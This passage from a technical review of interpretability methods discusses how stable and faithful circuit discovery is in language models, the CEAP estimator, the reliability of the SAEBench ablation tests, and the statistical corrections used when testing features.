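| Rephrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

For circuits of 100 edges, an overlap of 0.561 means about 72 shared edges, and 0.790 means about 88. Méloux and colleagues take the table to mean that the general mechanism survives changes of wording better than it survives sampling noise. That is doubtful, because a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a new sample of the same size. The rows probably differ in other ways too. The last one, for example, leaves out subject-verb agreement, which they didn't paraphrase.

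They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. The average in their experiments is far below 0.8.

### New settings on the same data

The most striking case is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the greater-than task. Using integrated gradients, Méloux and colleagues found a circuit of 28 edges when they summed the scores and patched in average values. When they instead took the median of the scores and patched in values from the counterfactual prompt, they found a circuit of 10 edges, and its overlap with the first was 0.086.

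That overlap corresponds to three shared edges, since 3/(10 + 28 − 3) = 0.086. The difference in size partly explains the low overlap, because circuits of 10 and 28 edges can't overlap by more than 10/28, or 0.36. The patching method seems to matter less than the median. Changing only the patching method gave a circuit of 16 edges with an overlap of 0.571, which is 16/28, so all 16 edges were in the 28-edge circuit.

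A median over prompts would be even riskier for SAE features, because a feature that is inactive on more than half of the prompts would score zero, however large its effect on the rest.

The two nearly separate circuits have almost the same error, 0.19 and 0.20, so neither is clearly the wrong one. On the other two tasks, every setting gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so we can learn little about the model from the low overlap between them.

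### Rephrased prompts

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) also works with edges and separates three kinds of variance. Resampling variance comes from drawing new prompts of the same kind, and rephrasing variance comes from wording them differently. Sample-wise variance is how much one circuit's faithfulness varies from prompt to prompt.

For resampling variance they propose a new estimator, CEAP. The version of integrated gradients usually applied to edges moves the model's input in equal steps from one prompt to the other, averages the slope over the steps, and multiplies it by the activation's total change. But equal steps at the input can move an activation by unequal amounts. CEAP multiplies each slope $g^k$ by the change in the activation $a$ during that step:

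$$\text{IG}=(a^K-a^0)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g^k,\qquad \text{CEAP}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g^k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k)$$

In a simplified version of their counterexample, activation P changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, with slopes of 1, 0 and 1. Its true effect is 2/3, which CEAP gives exactly. Integrated gradients multiply the total change by the average slope, which gives 5/3 × 2/3 ≈ 1.11. Activation Q changes by 1 at every step with a slope of 1/3, and both methods give its true effect of 1. Integrated gradients therefore rank P above Q, although Q has the larger effect.

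Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits found from each. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped more than those from integrated gradients, or about as much. They plot the overlap but don't report an average. CEAP's circuits weren't consistently more faithful. CEAP also wouldn't change the feature circuits of Marks and colleagues, because they move the activation itself in equal steps, and both formulas then give the same answer.

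CEAP doesn't remove the variance caused by rephrasing prompts. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within a group and hardly at all between groups. This may not conflict with the overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for rephrased prompts, because they averaged over a whole dataset before selecting edges and their paraphrases may have been closer to the original wording.

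A circuit found for one prompt can fail on another. The circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" has 712 edges, and the one for "The teachers the parent" (as in "the teachers the parent likes") has 754. They share about 164 edges. On the second prompt, the full model gives the right verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones. With the first prompt's circuit, it gives the wrong forms 0.22 more. The reverse swap does much less harm, reducing the right forms' lead on the first prompt from 0.35 to 0.26. Wu and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often circuits fail so badly.

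They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the task can be phrased in endless ways. That goes further than the data, which cover a limited set of templates and don't rule out a core shared across phrasings. But it is a good reason to name the templates when reporting a circuit.

The number of circuits counted for a task also depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) studied addition in Gemma-2-2B, divided into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand. It compared subtasks by the rank correlation between their full rankings of edge scores, without selecting edges. If a correlation of 0.4 is enough for two subtasks to count as using the same circuit, all 64 belong to one family. At 0.6 there are about five families, and near 1 each subtask forms its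 own.

The families seem to reflect real differences between problems. Problems with the longer number first fall into a different family from those with it second, and the model's accuracy can differ by more than 20% between the two. Rank correlation would need some care with SAE features, because thousands of them would be tied at zero effect.

### Faithfulness on a single prompt

Variance across samples is less worrying. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness, which is how far faithfulness is from 1. For one agreement prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 as the circuit grew, although adding edges should make a circuit more faithful.

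The cause is mostly the denominator. Faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, which is close to zero on some prompts. Here is an invented example:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Difference | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.375 |

The circuit's effect differs more from the model's on prompt 2, yet the ratio is 50 times larger on prompt 1. Averaging the two ratios gives about 10. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing, which gives |0.71 − 0.81| / 0.81, or 0.12. This also applies to feature circuits, since they use the same ratio. But summing first lets errors in opposite directions cancel, as they do here, so the average absolute difference (0.25) is worth reporting too.

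KL divergence, another common score, can fail purely because of rounding. Wu and colleagues found that some of Pythia-160M's smallest probabilities rounded to exactly zero in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, which made the divergence infinite.

### When different circuits do the same thing

Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that a replication failed. If a model can pass the same information along several routes, two searches may keep different routes and both describe the model correctly. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task. The model is given a sequence such as A B C D, some other words, and then A B C, and should continue with D. The rule is the same in all five conditions. Four use words from different frequency bands, from rare to common, and the fifth mixes all four bands.

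One study extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total, using ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and removes each one that hardly affects the output. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap between circuits was only 0.385 even within one word-frequency band, and 0.366 between bands. The gap was small in every model (0.013 to 0.032) but statistically reliable, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC keeps.

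Bayat Makou and colleagues then checked whether the circuits also work differently:

- **Transfer.** They started from the core of edges found in all five conditions, added the other edges from one band's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. The gain on the other bands was 81 to 97% as large.
- **Shared edges.** In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in accuracy between the core and the full circuits.
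- **Interchange.** They replaced the residual stream at the last token with its value from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the new prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

The transfer result shows that a circuit from one band works well on the others, but it doesn't show that the edges unique to that band do. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as specific to one band, but the gains equal the whole difference between the core and the full circuit. They also report that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The test therefore seems to have added every edge outside the core, including many that several bands share.

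A positive control shows that the tests can detect different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to apply one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or looking up a memorised answer, depending on the first token. Separate ablations confirmed that six models used different components for the two rules. In these models, adding edges from one rule's circuit gave no benefit on the other rule. The overlap between the two rules' circuits was 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches on the same rule.

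On this task, circuits transfer between word-frequency bands, with some exceptions. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rarer bands' circuits. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, which also varied only word frequency, circuits transferred well in all five models.

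These tests don't show that circuits for different templates are interchangeable. A new template changes the sentence structure, and transfer failed in the senators and teachers example. It is also unknown whether SAE features behave the same way, because the tests didn't cover features within a component. The interchange test can't settle this, since it swaps the whole activation vector and would work whichever features carried the information.

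In a replication with SAE features, it would therefore make sense to patch the original features on the new prompts before comparing them with the features selected on those prompts. If the original features still have their effect, a low overlap may only mean that the search found a different one of several adequate sets. If they don't, the result depends on the prompts.

The experiment also shows a problem with how many studies evaluate connections. They keep every outgoing edge of a selected component, even if the search chose only one of them. For the core edges alone, this raised accuracy by 0.22 to 0.85 compared with keeping only the chosen edges. Faithfulness scores for feature circuits have the same problem when they come from ablating features. Every remaining feature keeps all its connections, so the score supports the choice of features but not the choice of connections between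 them.

### Averaging scores and dropping unstable edges

Combining several scores may help if individual scores are noisy. In the circuit track of the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, which also used heads, MLP blocks and the edges between them, one team averaged the scores from attribution patching, two kinds of integrated gradients and a learned mask. Arad and colleagues report the distance from the full model's behaviour on private test prompts, which should be 0, and the area under the faithfulness curve on the same prompts, which is higher for circuits that favour the right answer and can exceed 1.

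| Model and task | Best single method, distance | Average of four, distance | Best single method, area | Average of four, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 0.02 | 0.03 | 2.30 | 2.43 |
| Qwen-2.5, indirect object | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.63 | 1.88 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.16 | 1.19 |

Averaging raises the area but hardly changes the distance, so the resulting circuits do the task better without matching the model more closely. The multiple-choice test has only 50 private prompts, so the differences in the last row could easily be noise.

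Another team bootstrapped the training prompts and removed edges whose effect changed sign between samples. They also kept a fixed share of positive edges and replaced the usual greedy construction with an optimisation method. Their circuits matched or slightly improved on the best existing distance in several settings, such as 0.03 against 0.04 for Gemma-2 on easy science questions. But on multiple choice with Llama-3.1, the distance was 0.45, against 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Because the scores reflect all three changes combined, they don't show how much the sign filter contributed.

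Both measures concern performance, so the shared task's results also don't show whether averaging or filtering makes circuits more repeatable. The filter would be easy to apply to SAE features. It would remove features whose average effect is uncertain, but also features that truly help on some prompts and hurt on others, which a researcher may want to keep.

### How reliable the SAE benchmarks are

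The evaluation itself can be unstable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing SAEs. Two of them are the ablation tests that Gerasimov and colleagues used: spurious correlation removal, an automated version of SHIFT, and targeted probe perturbation, which tries to disrupt only one classifier.

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the test's random seed. If the five scores have standard deviation $s$, a single run on each of two SAEs can tell them apart with 95% confidence only when their scores differ by more than $2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s$, or about $3.93s$.

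| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with 5 features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Probing with 1 feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, changing the target attribute | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Removing a cue, 10 features ablated | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Removing a cue, 500 features ablated | 0.351 | 0.086 |
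| Targeted perturbation, 50 features ablated | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| Targeted perturbation, 500 features ablated | 0.345 | 0.039 |

The pooled dictionary of Gerasimov and colleagues lost 0.011 on cue removal and 0.017 on targeted perturbation, both smaller than any limit in the table for those tests. If each score came from a single run, the losses may not be real.

Chanin next trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them at many points during training. When 500 features were ablated, scores on both ablation tests fell as training continued. With the usual 10 features ablated, cue-removal scores still fell for two of the four SAEs. Longer training improves reconstruction but may not make features better for editing, so the lower scores may not count against the tests. The results on synthetic data are stronger evidence because the true features are known.

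Chanin trained 35 SAEs on activations built from 16,384 known features, and compared each test's ranking of the SAEs with how closely their directions matched the true ones. Probing's ranking agreed fairly well, with rank correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.9. With 10 features ablated, the correlation was −0.03 for targeted perturbation and 0.65 for cue removal. With 500 ablated, the correlation for cue removal fell to −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with 10 ablated, a perfect SAE made from the true features scored lower on cue removal than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

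The tests also often failed to distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded the noise, and four of those seven measure only reconstruction. On several common settings of the ablation tests, a different variant scored best for each of the three seeds, so choosing a variant from a single run would be more or less random.

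Chanin advises against using either ablation test to compare SAEs. This weakens claims that one kind of SAE is better for causal work because it scores a few hundredths higher on them. It doesn't undermine the original SHIFT experiment, in which people chose the features and Marks and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy directly. The most reliable test was probing on 113 datasets, but that measures whether features contain information, not whether they have an effect.

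### Thresholds, intervals and thousands of tests

A threshold is easier to trust if changing it doesn't change the conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose their threshold on the mixed condition, weighing the circuit's size against how far its predictions diverged from the full model's on separate validation prompts, and then applied it to every band. Using the next higher or lower threshold changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two to three, but changed the transfer figures by at most 5.5 percentage points. Researchers could run the same check on feature circuits by reporting the main result at two or three neighbouring thresholds.

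Testing on held-out prompts removes the bias from choosing and testing features on the same data, but it gives weaker evidence that a result generalizes if those prompts come from the same templates as the ones used to choose the features. The shared task's private test for indirect object identification goes a little further by using names and objects that don't appear in the public data. The findings on rephrasing suggest holding out whole templates as well.

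Templates also matter for confidence intervals. Suppose a feature's effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.3, and between prompts within a template with a standard deviation of 0.5. A researcher tests 1,000 prompts spread evenly over five templates. Treating all 1,000 as independent gives a standard error of about 0.018. For a claim about templates in general, the correct value is

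$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{5}+\frac{0.5^2}{1000}}\approx 0.135$$

The naive interval is too narrow by a factor of more than seven, and more prompts from the same five templates would hardly help. Resampling whole templates can correct the interval, but five templates are too few for a good estimate.

Pooling different models can be just as misleading. Across all five Pythia models, the share of edges common to every condition had a correlation of 0.96 with relative circuit size. But the correlation averaged 0.01 within individual models, so the pooled result came from differences between the models.

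Tests on thousands of features also need a correction. If 10,000 features have no effect and a researcher tests each at the 5% level, about 500 will look significant. Bayat Makou and colleagues corrected their tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. For $N$ features it works like this:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $0.05 \times k/N$.
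3. Accept the features at ranks 1 to $k$.

To accept 200 of 10,000 features, the procedure requires the 200th smallest p-value to be at most 0.001. About 10 of those 200 may be false positives. The guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of correlated tests, but it may fail for SAE features that split one concept between them.

The first cut-off in that example is 0.000005, and a small permutation test can't produce a p-value that low. For subject-verb agreement, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the real result with all 216 ways of relabelling their circuits, so no p-value could be below 1/216, or about 0.005. That was low enough for five models, but to detect a single feature among 10,000, a researcher would need at least 200,000 relabellings.

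To show that an effect differs between two conditions, one has to test the difference directly, because significance in one condition but not the other isn't enough. On the agreement task, Pythia-410M's circuits did slightly better on their own band when Bayat Makou and colleagues patched in values from other prompts (a gain of 0.019, significant after correction). With zero ablation, the gain was 0.002 and not significant. The difference between the two gains wasn't significant either (p = 0.22). The same applies to a feature that passes a test on one set of prompts and fails on another.
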